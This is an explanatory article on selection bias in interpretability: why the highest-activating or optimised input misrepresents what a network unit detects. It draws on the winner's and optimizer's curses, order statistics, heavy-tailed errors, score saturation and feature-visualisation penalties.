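# Selection bias when the top-scoring input is used to explain a model

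## How a top-scoring input comes to stand for what a model has learned

A neural network learns from examples, and nobody decides in advance what its internal parts will respond to, so researchers have to find out after training. One common way is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, see which one activates a given part most strongly, and treat that input as representative of what the part has learned.

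Suppose a researcher wants to explain a single unit in a network that sorts photographs. The researcher passes 50,000 photographs through the network and records how strongly the unit responds to each. The strongest response, 14.2, is to a photograph of a lighthouse at dusk with red and white bands, so the researcher labels the unit "lighthouse". That photograph alone can't show whether the label is right. The unit may instead respond to red and white stripes of any kind, and barber's poles, awnings and deckchairs may fill most of the places just below the top. The lighthouse might have come first because the bare sky and glare of light in that photograph also raised the unit's response slightly.

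The score is the number used to rank the photographs. The candidate pool is everything the researcher scored before choosing, and N is its size, here 50,000. An argmax explanation is the highest-scoring member of the pool (argmax is the mathematical term for the item at which a quantity is largest). Choosing this way creates a selection bias because part of the top score tends to come from peculiarities of that photograph, which may therefore misrepresent the concept it illustrates.

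### What researchers score

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. In a classifier, the last layer holds one number per class, called a logit, which has no upper bound. To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

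Whether a researcher ranks inputs by logit or by probability can matter a good deal. With two classes, and the other class's logit at 0, a logit of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995 and a logit of 20 gives 0.999999998. The probabilities are almost equal even though one logit is twice the other. This is called saturation, when a bounded score is so close to its maximum that it can no longer be used to tell inputs apart.

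Single units often make poor objects of study because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, describes the most popular family of remedies, which includes the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a very large set of internal parts, only a few of which are active at once. Each part corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that direction is called an SAE feature. The score of a piece of text is how strongly the feature is active on it.

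Candidates can be graphs or vectors as well as photographs or sentences. A network that classifies molecules takes graphs as input, with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, so the top-scoring candidate is a graph. In steering, researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector. The candidates are then vectors, or strengths at which to add one, and a person or another model often scores the resulting text.

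### Three ways of getting a winner

The lighthouse came from ranking existing data, which Sharkey and colleagues call the simplest method. This is still routine. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for describing SAE features in words, takes each feature's text snippets from the public archive Neuronpedia, ranks them by their highest activation and keeps up to twelve. In one experiment in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a language model describes each feature from ten passages drawn at random from the top hundred. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a broader mixture, with up to ten top examples and five more from each quartile of the feature's nonzero activations. These procedures show several high-scoring examples instead of one, which makes the selection less extreme but doesn't remove it.

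A researcher can also generate the pool, using a program or a language model to produce many candidates, such as artificial molecules, one-sentence descriptions of a unit, or replies from a steered model. The researcher then scores them all and keeps the best. When the candidates are samples from a model, this is called best-of-n sampling. The pool contains whatever the generator tends to produce, and the researcher can increase the number of candidates, N, at will.

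Optimisation constructs an image instead of choosing one from a list. It starts from some image x, often random noise, and computes the gradient of the score, ∇s(x), which gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. It then changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the score, x ← x + η∇s(x), where η is the step size, and repeats both steps many times. The candidate pool is in effect every image the procedure could reach, so N has no useful value.

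An input optimised to score highest can lie very far from ordinary data. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to images of Gaussian noise. Optimising an input for that unit may produce a plain grey square. When a Gaussian distribution covers thousands of pixels, its single most probable image is the average one, which is flat grey, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell some distance away and look like television static. The grey square therefore resembles none of the images that usually excite the unit in ordinary data.

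### Why researchers look at the top

Researchers have good reasons to rely on top-scoring inputs, and the plainest is that they are easy to find. Ranking the inputs takes one pass through the network for each, followed by a sort. Checking what the inputs contain takes far more work. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people check every image in a dataset would cost about $600 for one neuron and one description. Sharkey and colleagues mention an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million features, too many for anyone to read through the full range of inputs for each.

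Random sampling would take as little effort as picking the top-scoring inputs, but it can easily miss the concept a unit responds to. Most concepts are rare, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, so a small random sample may well contain no example of the concept. For a unit that responds to one photograph in ten thousand, looking at the top-scoring inputs is close to the only practical way to begin.

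The top example also shows which input in the pool activates the unit most strongly. Someone looking for inputs that might trigger an unwanted behaviour could reasonably care more about the extreme than the average. The example's vividness can both help and mislead. Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as essential to building understanding, but they warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not the picture is faithful.

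Sharkey and colleagues treat a description drawn from top examples as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Top examples do little harm when used this way, but they can mislead when the untested description becomes the feature's label. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on mentions of atomic bombs and nuclear weapons, and more weakly on mentions of troops, attacks and threats. Someone who saw only the top examples would have given this feature too narrow a name.

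### The curse in auctions and in decisions

Economists and decision analysts know a close relative of this problem as the winner's curse, a name that comes from the oil business. On 10 September 1969, the State of Alaska auctioned drilling rights on its North Slope. It sold 164 of the 179 tracts offered for $900,041,605, according to the Alaska Division of Oil and Gas' *Summary of All Lease Sale Results*. The second-highest bids totaled only $370 million. Thaler (1988) reports in *The Winner's Curse* that the winning bid was at least double the runner-up on 77% of the tracts and at least four times as high on 26%.

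The oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to whoever pumps it, so bids differ largely because estimates differ. Suppose the estimates are right on average, some too high and some too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the tract tends to go to whoever overrated it most. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three employees of the oil company Atlantic Richfield (Arco), set out this reasoning in 1971. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, credits them with coining "winner's curse" and traces their work to a sale in which Arco won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. The abstract of *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their claim that even if a company's estimates are correct on average, its estimates for the tracts it wins will tend to prove too high.

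The Alaskan figures fit this account but do not prove it. Thaler notes that they do not show anyone behaving irrationally, and a bidder who understands the curse can allow for it by bidding well below the estimate. He also describes a classroom experiment that gives clearer evidence. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 auctions among business students for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students undervalued the jars, guessing $5.13 on average, yet the average winning bid was $10.01, about $2 more than a jar was worth.

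Thaler counts a winning bidder as cursed even if the tract is profitable, as long as it is worth less than estimated. This milder form of the curse, disappointment without financial loss, is the one that applies to explanations, because nobody pays for them.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimizer's curse, which affects a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest, even without rival bidders. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and correct on average, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With ten such options, the average rises to 1.54. Because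 each estimate is unbiased, the disappointment comes entirely from picking the highest.

A two-line proof, also in Ben-Haim's notes, extends the result to options of unequal worth. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(A) − value(A) ≥ estimate(A) − value(B) ≥ estimate(B) − value(B).

The chosen option, A, has the highest estimate, and B is worth at least as much as A, so estimate(A) − value(A) is at least as large as estimate(B) − value(B). Since estimates are correct on average, estimate(B) − value(B) averages zero. The overestimate of A therefore averages zero or more.

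Real differences between the options reduce the expected disappointment, because the option that is truly best then scores highest more often. The reduction is smaller than the original article suggested. In a correction to that article, Smith and Winkler (2007) report a simulation error. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first printed. The figure for equal options is still 0.85.

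Researchers keep rediscovering this bias. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) lists cases of it in economics, auctions, decision-making and the evaluation of algorithms. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls co-writing a paper, cited three times in twenty years, that overlapped heavily with one Smith and Winkler had published a year earlier.

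### Exact scores and noisy scores

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of how organisations choose, compares auctions with model selection. In an auction, many judges score one item and the highest score wins, whereas in model selection, one judge scores many items and the highest-scoring item wins. Explaining a unit by its top photograph looks like model selection, with the unit as the judge.

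An oil company's estimate is a guess, and a second team of geologists would have arrived at a different number, but a unit's activation is repeatable. Running the lighthouse photograph through the same network again gives 14.2 again, so the photograph will still excite the unit more than the other 49,999 do. The error enters when someone infers from "this photograph scores highest" that "this unit detects lighthouses". Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers too often make this kind of inference without verifying its underlying assumption, that individual examples faithfully represent whatever they illustrate.

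One can write the score as s(x) = c(x) + e(x), where c(x) comes from the concept, such as the stripes, and e(x) comes from features peculiar to the photograph, such as the glare and the bare sky. Neither part changes from one run to the next, but e(x) varies across 50,000 photographs, so a search for the largest s(x) tends to pick photographs in which e(x) happens to be large, much as an auction tends to pick the company with the largest error. A fresh test therefore needs a new photograph with the same concept, and a striped tower without the glare will probably score lower. The split is more a way of reasoning than a measurement, since nobody observes c(x) separately and its value depends on which concept one has in mind.

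This can be called a winner's curse even when nothing in the score is random, though some readers may object. The mathematics does not require the random noise found in auction bids, because Arbuzov's formula for the winner's overestimate uses the whole error in a score, including a judge's lasting preference for particular candidates. Few papers on explaining networks use the term. Leavitt and Morcos write of unverified assumptions, and *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which one neuron's top sentences suggested different concepts in different datasets, calls its finding an illusion.

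Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) offer more direct support in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They show that stable, systematic errors in a predictive model also produce the winner's curse, which they say earlier work had shown only for random noise. They simulated a scheme for matching refugees to cities in which no assignment could raise expected employment above what random assignment achieves. The usual way of evaluating such schemes still showed gains of around 60%. Their subject is decision policies, so the result applies to neurons only by analogy, but the mechanism requires only that errors differ between candidates and that someone picks the top one. They also show that the bias can remain even when the evaluation uses a separate model trained on separate data. For an exact activation, scoring the same photograph again cannot correct a misleading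 score, because the number will be the same each time.

When a score comes from a judge or a few test prompts, the classical form of selection bias, which is caused by noise, also applies. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters who said whether an image showed a given concept, in a test using neurons chosen for their clear concepts, such as lizards. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, each of five random draws of passages produces its own description of a feature and its own set of scores, so if someone kept only the best-scoring description, its score would partly reflect luck.

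This effect is easy to underestimate. If twenty equally good steering vectors each have an independent 50% chance of success on any prompt, and each is tried on ten prompts, the top-scoring vector will average about 7.9 successes. On ten new prompts, the same vector will average about five. In practice, a vector may also suit the original ten prompts for reasons unrelated to the behaviour it is meant to produce. Having a second judge rate the same replies would then correct for chance errors in the first judge's ratings, but not for the vector's fit to those prompts.

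## What taking the maximum does to the input that is chosen

The size of the bias depends on the number of candidates and on how their scores vary. A larger pool can yield a better or worse example of the concept, depending on the conditions.

### How far out the winner lies

We can treat the pool as N independent draws from a large population of inputs, and describe each input by u, the share of the population that scores below it. The winner falls below a given u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N. With 64 candidates, 0.99^64 is about 0.53, so the winner comes from the top 1% of the population nearly half the time. With 1,000 candidates, it comes from outside the top 1% only about once in 23,000 searches.

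This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, because only the ranks matter. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to study best-of-n sampling. The paper points out that a flaw affecting only the top 1% of scores can decide which candidate is chosen, even though it hardly changes any average over the whole pool.

Working out how high the winner scores requires an assumption about the distribution. Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), with density φ(x) and cumulative probability Φ(x). The maximum of N scores lies below x with probability Φ(x)^N, and its average is

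E(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx.

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a formula for every rank in a sorted sample, and this is the case for the highest rank. The integral has no convenient general solution but is easy to compute numerically. It is about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. Smith and Winkler's decision-maker overrates the highest-rated of ten equal options by the same 1.54.

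Textbooks often use √(2 ln N) instead, where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance that one normal score exceeds x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so about N·e^(−x²/2) of N scores exceed x, which equals one when x = √(2 ln N). This formula gives 2.15, 3.03, 3.72 and 4.29 for the same four pools, all too high. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares a dozen methods, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer formula, (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which works from two candidates up to a hundred million.

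For the 50,000 photographs in the lighthouse example, the formula gives an average maximum of about 4.2. The average grows very slowly beyond that, reaching only about 6.4 with ten billion candidates. The maximum also varies little from one pool to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 at N = 1,000.

### How the winning score divides

As before, the score is s(x) = c(x) + e(x), where c comes from the concept and e from whatever is peculiar to the input. Suppose c and e are independent and normal, s has a standard deviation of 1, and c accounts for a quarter of the variance of s. Then c has a standard deviation of √0.25 = 0.5, and e has a standard deviation of √0.75 ≈ 0.87.

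With 1,000 candidates the winner scores 3.24 on average. Many combinations of c and e add up to 3.24, and the likeliest is the one that needs the least improbable values of both. The density of a pair (c, e) is proportional to

exp(−c²/(2 × 0.25) − e²/(2 × 0.75)),

and among pairs with the same sum s, this is largest at c = 0.25s and e = 0.75s. Because the distribution is normal, those are also the averages. The concept therefore contributes 0.81 to the winning score and idiosyncrasy contributes 2.43. Dividing each by its own standard deviation puts the winner about 1.6 standard deviations up on the concept and 2.8 on idiosyncrasy.

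The winner is a decent example of the concept but a very unusual input in other respects. In a pool of 1,000, about 50 inputs are more than 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on the concept, but only two or three are more than 2.8 above it on idiosyncrasy. The input that shows the concept most strongly will probably not rank near the top, because its score averages 1.6 and about 50 candidates score higher than that.

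A new input with as much of the concept as the top-scoring input, but with typical peculiarities, would score 0.81 on average. Three quarters of the top-scoring input's lead would disappear. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

If h is the concept's share of the variance, the winner lies √h·E(N) standard deviations above the mean on the concept and √(1−h)·E(N) above it on idiosyncrasy, so the ratio between the two does not depend on the pool size N. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner from 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations on the concept and from 2.8 to 3.3 on idiosyncrasy. The input chosen from the larger pool is therefore both a stronger example of the concept and a stranger input.

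Looking at the top ten of 1,000 inputs instead of the top one lowers the average score only to about 2.6 and does not change the proportions. It still helps if the peculiarities differ from one input to the next while the concept recurs, because a viewer can then look for what the ten have in common.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested the same arithmetic on language models that rewrite their own instructions. A model proposed four rewrites at a time. Hu and Tang picked the one that scored best on a small set of test items, then scored it again on items not used in the choice. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average rewrite survived, depending on the setting. The two-part model predicted the surviving share with a mean error of 0.064 across nine settings and several sizes of test set. The error fell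 to 0.034 when they replaced the normal curve with the actual distribution of effects. The normal version's predictions were too high where the distribution had heavy tails. Their e is measurement noise rather than the content of a photograph, so the experiment supports the mathematics of the split but not any particular value of h for a neural network.

### Why the shape of the tail matters

A distribution has a heavy tail when the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. If the idiosyncratic part, e, has such a tail, the winner's score no longer divides in fixed proportions between c and e. Under a normal distribution, each equal increase in e reduces its probability by a larger factor than the last, so a high score most likely comes from high values of both parts. With a heavy tail, further increases in e eventually reduce its probability very little,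 so a very high score most likely comes from an enormous e and an ordinary c.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved versions of both results for reward models, which are networks trained to score a language model's replies. They write the score as true value plus error and examine how the average true value of replies scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavy tail and the true value a lighter one, that average falls back to the average over all replies, so an extreme score carries no information. If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average grows without bound.

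Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. An argmax explanation can suffer from the weak form, where the top-scoring input shows the concept no better than a random input, or the strong form, where it shows the concept worse than a random input.

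Many concepts can only be absent, present or somewhere between, so it makes sense to put a ceiling on c. Gui and colleagues did this, again with independent error, and found that the result depends on the error's tail:

- With normal error, the winner approaches the full concept as N grows.
- With Laplace error, whose tail decays exponentially, it levels off between the average and the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed error, it eventually returns to the average.

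In simulations with up to 512 candidates, heavy-tailed errors produced the predicted rise and fall. The mildest heavy tail tested (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom) produced no fall within 512 candidates, although in theory one must eventually come. A curve that is still rising at the largest N tested may therefore fall for a larger pool.

A rare quirk has a similar effect, though it isn't strictly heavy-tailed. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 carries an agency's watermark, which is unrelated to the concept but adds six standard deviations to the unit's score. The table gives average values for the top-scoring photograph, with each part of the score in units of its own standard deviation.

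| Candidates (N) | Top score, no watermarks | Concept part | Idiosyncratic part | Concept part with rare watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.17 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.81 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.34 | 0.75 |

With 100 candidates, the pool usually contains no watermarked photograph, so the watermark hardly matters. With 1,000, the pool contains at least one 63% of the time, and when it does, a watermarked photograph nearly always gets the top score. With 10,000, there are about ten, and the search is effectively choosing among them. Picking the best of the ten produces the slight recovery in the last row. A researcher who had checked the method only on pools of 100 would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

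These reassuring results assume that the idiosyncratic part varies equally at every level of the concept, and they can reverse if it doesn't. Gui and colleagues show that if normally distributed errors vary most where true value is low, the winner can be worse than a random pick. In one simulation where selection failed, the scorer's rank accuracy was still 0.828. A unit's errors could follow this pattern if it responded steadily to striped objects and erratically to everything else. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case where the error depends so closely on the goal that a lighter tail makes matters worse.

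It isn't clear how often real scores have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found scores that mostly looked close to normal, including those for 16,000 replies from a chat model. This is mildly encouraging for choosing among a steered model's replies, but it is little evidence about the activations of a single unit. Light-tailed scores also only suggest that the errors are light-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice.

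### When a wider group overtakes a better one

The same competition arises between two groups of candidates, such as photographs that show the concept and photographs that don't. If the first group scores higher on average but the second group's scores vary more, the top-scoring candidate in a small pool usually comes from the first group. The wider spread matters more as the pool grows, so in a large pool the top-scoring candidate tends to come from the second group.

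Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for the crossover. They derived it for right and wrong answers from a language model, ranked by a reward model, and it applies to photographs only by analogy. The best of n normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Writing c for the correct answers and w for the wrong ones, they set the two maxima equal,

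μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n),

and solved for n:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

When the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.4, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.16) = 3.125 and the crossover n* is about 23. The crossover is very sensitive to the spreads, and halving their difference to 0.2 raises it to about 270,000.

The formula is only a rough guide because it uses √(2 ln n), which overestimates the expected maximum. The two groups' expected maxima are equal when the expected maximum of n standard normal scores is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which exact calculation puts at 98 candidates in each group. Still, in simulations with normal scores, Yano and colleagues found that accuracy peaked close to the predicted n*. The formula also ignores the sizes of the groups. If only one photograph in a hundred shows the concept, the other group has 99 times as many candidates and may have the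 higher maximum even when the total number of candidates is small.

Something like this pattern occurs in data. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers had the higher average score, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. But Gui and colleagues, using public pools of 32 answers per prompt, found that few reward models did worse as N grew, and all the failures were in code generation. The two findings are compatible, since a crossover at several hundred candidates can't appear in a pool of 32.

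### Scores that reach a ceiling

A bounded score can also fail by giving its top value to many candidates at once. If each of 10,000 candidates has a 1% chance of getting the top score, about 100 of them will tie for first place, and in most pools the number will be between 80 and 120. The tie-breaking rule then determines which one is presented as the explanation. NumPy's argmax function, for example, returns the first maximum in the list, so the choice may depend on the order of the files.

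In exact arithmetic, a ceiling need not cause ties. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z into a probability that always increases with z and never reaches 1, so ranking by p and ranking by z give the same order. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 2⁻²³, about 0.00000012. Once e^(−z) falls below half that gap, at z = 24 ln 2 or about 16.6, adding it to 1 gives 1, and the computed probability is exactly 1. Rounding the exact probability to the nearest 32-bit number would give 1 from about 17.3, so the ceiling is near a logit of 17 either way. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, it is near 6.

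When scores saturate, breaking ties at random makes the chosen input less extreme. Suppose the logits of 10,000 inputs are normally distributed and the top 1% all round to a probability of 1. A random member of that 1% averages 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, whereas the highest of the 10,000 logits averages 3.85. If the concept carries a quarter of the variance, as before, the random pick averages 1.3 standard deviations above the mean on the concept and 2.3 on idiosyncrasy, compared with 1.9 and 3.3 for the true maximum. However, the person looking at the explanation sees only one input with a score of 1.000 and can't tell that 99 others tied with it. Some methods that generate graphs to explain a classifier have the same problem.

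With several classes, probability and logit can rank inputs differently even in exact arithmetic. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by dividing by a sum over all classes, so the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the others. A photograph with logits of 10 for zebra, 8 for horse and 8 for cow has a zebra probability of 0.787. A second photograph with logits of 6, 0 and 0 has a zebra probability of 0.995. The second has the higher probability even though its logits indicate less evidence of a zebra, because they indicate almost none of a horse or a cow.

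When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) optimised images to represent a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they maximised the logit rather than the probability so that the search would concentrate on that class. They report that optimising the probability gave less prominent images. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also reports better images from logits, but says the reason may instead be that the softmax is harder to optimise through. There is good reason to think so, because the probability p changes with its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p). At a probability of 0.99995, that rate is only about 0.00005, so the gradient nearly vanishes.

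Which score to use depends on the purpose. Ranking by logit favours inputs that contain a lot of evidence for the class, even if they contain as much for other classes, while ranking by probability favours unambiguous inputs, some of which show the class only faintly.

### The most probable image and the typical image

The grey square, the best input for a unit that responds to Gaussian noise, is a failure caused by geometry in many dimensions, not by rounding or a lucky peculiarity of the input. Ferenc Huszár explains this geometry in a blog post, *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*.

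If an image has 10,000 pixels whose values are independent standard normal numbers, with 0 as mid-grey, its probability density depends only on its distance r from the all-grey image. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so it is highest at r = 0. But the volume at distance r grows like r^9,999, and the product of volume and density peaks at r ≈ 100, so nearly every sample lies between 98 and 102 from the all-grey image. The all-grey image has about e^5,000 times the density of a typical sample.

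Suppose the unit's activation rises with this density, for instance s(x) = −r²/2. The gradient of that score is −x, so each optimisation step multiplies every pixel by slightly less than 1, and the static fades until the image is plain grey. A search through 10,000 existing noise images uses the same score but can only choose from those images. Their distances from the centre have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the highest-scoring one lies around 97.3 from the centre and looks like static, as all the others do.

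Huszár adds that the result could be the same grey square if the unit responded to correlated noise, in which neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Two units that detect visibly different textures could then have identical optimal images. Huszár concludes that people should not take a strange optimal image as evidence that a neuron detects something other than what they had thought. But the example depends on how the unit computes its response. A unit that responded most strongly at a distance of exactly 100 would have static as its optimal image. Researchers seldom know the form of the response in advance, so they can't tell from the optimal image alone which case they are in.

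Here the idiosyncratic part of the score is zero and only the concept part remains, but the highest-scoring input is still unrepresentative of typical inputs. This is one argument for sampling inputs with a probability that rises exponentially with the score, which favours high scores without always choosing the highest-scoring input.

### Luck and exploitation

The ordinary winner's curse comes from luck. In another set of 50,000 photographs, the top-scoring photograph would probably score highest because of something other than glare and a bare sky.

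A search can also find inputs on which the score is consistently wrong. Networks learn from a limited range of data, and outside that range their outputs need not correspond to anything meaningful. A strong enough search tends to leave that range, because large errors that raise the score are available outside it. *Feature Visualization* reports that optimising an image for a neuron without any constraint produces noise and high-frequency patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in real life. Starting again with a different step size doesn't help. The search finds the same weakness every time, so the result isn't due to luck.

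The same thing can happen when the candidates are samples from a model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers per problem and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On a harder set of reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues argue that larger pools contain more answers unlike those the reward model learned from, and that some of these score well for spurious reasons.

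The explanation was tested by training a second network on typical answers only and using its prediction error to measure how strange each answer was. Subtracting this error from the reward model's score held accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 answers. On the harder set, choosing the least strange answer without using the reward model gave 22.1%. These results fit exploitation much better than luck, because penalising strange answers would have done little good if the reward model's errors had been unrelated to strangeness.

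Repeating the search on a second, independent pool often shows whether an input won by luck or by exploitation. Exploitation keeps producing winners of the same kind, whereas lucky winners have unrelated peculiarities. The watermark falls between the two, because the unit consistently overrates it but it is an ordinary property of ordinary photographs. A statistical correction that shrinks the winner's score towards the average can allow for luck, but it will not make an exploited input more representative.

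### When the bias disappears

With only one candidate, there is no selection and so no bias. With more than one, the bias is largest when the candidates are equally good, because then only their peculiarities determine which one is chosen. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves both results for models competing on a shared test set. It also proves that one further observation adds no bias when one candidate is so far ahead that the observation cannot change which candidate wins. If the observation can move any candidate's total by at most b in either direction, a lead of more than 2b is enough.

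For photographs, the lead that removes the bias has to be in the concept part of the score. If peculiarities can add or subtract at most 1 point and one photograph is more than 2 points ahead of all others on the concept, it wins whatever the peculiarities are, so its own are no more favourable than average. By the same bound, a photograph whose observed score leads by more than 2 points must have the most of the concept. Normal and heavy-tailed errors have no such limit, so with them a lead makes the bias small but never exactly zero.

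The bias also becomes negligible when the concept accounts for nearly all of the score's variance. If it accounts for 95%, the winner among 1,000 candidates is about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the concept and 0.7 above on idiosyncrasy, and idiosyncrasy contributes only 0.16 of the winner's score of 3.24. The maximum can still be unrepresentative if the search can construct its own inputs, as the grey square shows.

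When scores are noisy, taking more measurements per candidate also reduces the bias. If the noise is normal and the candidates are equally good, the formulas of de la Pena and colleagues imply that the bias in an average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, so four times as many test prompts should halve it. Hu and Tang found roughly this in the self-rewriting loops they studied. After 11 to 20 rounds, the final instruction's score on the selection items exceeded its accuracy on fresh items by 13.6 percentage points with 16 selection items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

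## Images optimised to excite a unit or class

Activation maximisation is the usual name for constructing an image from noise by taking small steps along the gradient of a score. Researchers call the resulting images feature visualisations. Most images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to SAE features in an image network, and *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies it to a model that predicts the brain's response to images.

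### A search with almost no limits

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most of the networks in this section, has about 1.3 million training images. The optimisation program tries only a few thousand images, but the gradient gives the effect of every pixel at once, so the program can reach much higher scores than a search through photographs.

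Suppose that nudging any one of the image's 150,528 numbers by a fixed amount raises or lowers a unit's activation by 0.00001, depending on the direction of the nudge. If the program nudges every number in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the total change has a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.00001, or about 0.004. If it nudges every number in the direction that raises the activation, the effects add up to about 1.5, which is 388 standard deviations above the average for random nudges. The best of ten billion random attempts would average about 6.4 standard deviations above it.

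Real units are not linear, so this sum holds only for small changes. But it explains how a barely noticeable speckle can excite a unit strongly. Such speckles are closely related to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network respond wrongly. The network's design also contributes. According to *Feature Visualization*, layers that skip or merge neighbouring pixels leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which then appear in the optimised image.

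The program climbs to a nearby peak in the score, which may not be the highest, and different starting noise can lead to a different peak. An optimised image is therefore only roughly an argmax explanation, even when it scores far above ordinary photographs. Bladon and Bent optimised images for a brain region that responds to faces, and the predicted response to these images was about four times as high as to a photograph of a face. They regard the images as artificial super-stimuli, not standard examples of a face.

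### How the penalty shapes the picture

To get an image that people can read, researchers usually maximise

s(x) − λR(x),

where s(x) is the score, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ at zero, the result is mostly noise. With a very large λ, it is nearly blank. The researcher picks something in between, often by eye.

The penalty then decides part of what a viewer sees. A common choice for R adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This penalises fine stripes much more than broad ones of the same contrast. If k is the number of stripes across the image and a is their strength, the penalty is roughly proportional to k²a². Now take a unit that responds equally to broad and fine stripes, so that each kind adds wa to its activation. The best strength for each is the one that maximises wa − λk²a², which is

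a = w / (2λk²).

Stripes ten times as fine appear at a hundredth of the strength. The optimised image shows broad stripes and almost no fine ones, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit prefers broad stripes. *Feature Visualization* notes that penalties of this kind suppress real edges along with the noise.

Another approach shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements can build up. *SALVE* combines this with penalties on large pixel values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also uses random movements.

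*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO, a method that treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at values typical of natural images and adjusts only the positions. The balance between coarse and fine detail therefore comes from natural images, regardless of what excites the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that hand-designed constraints of all these kinds may introduce outside biases.

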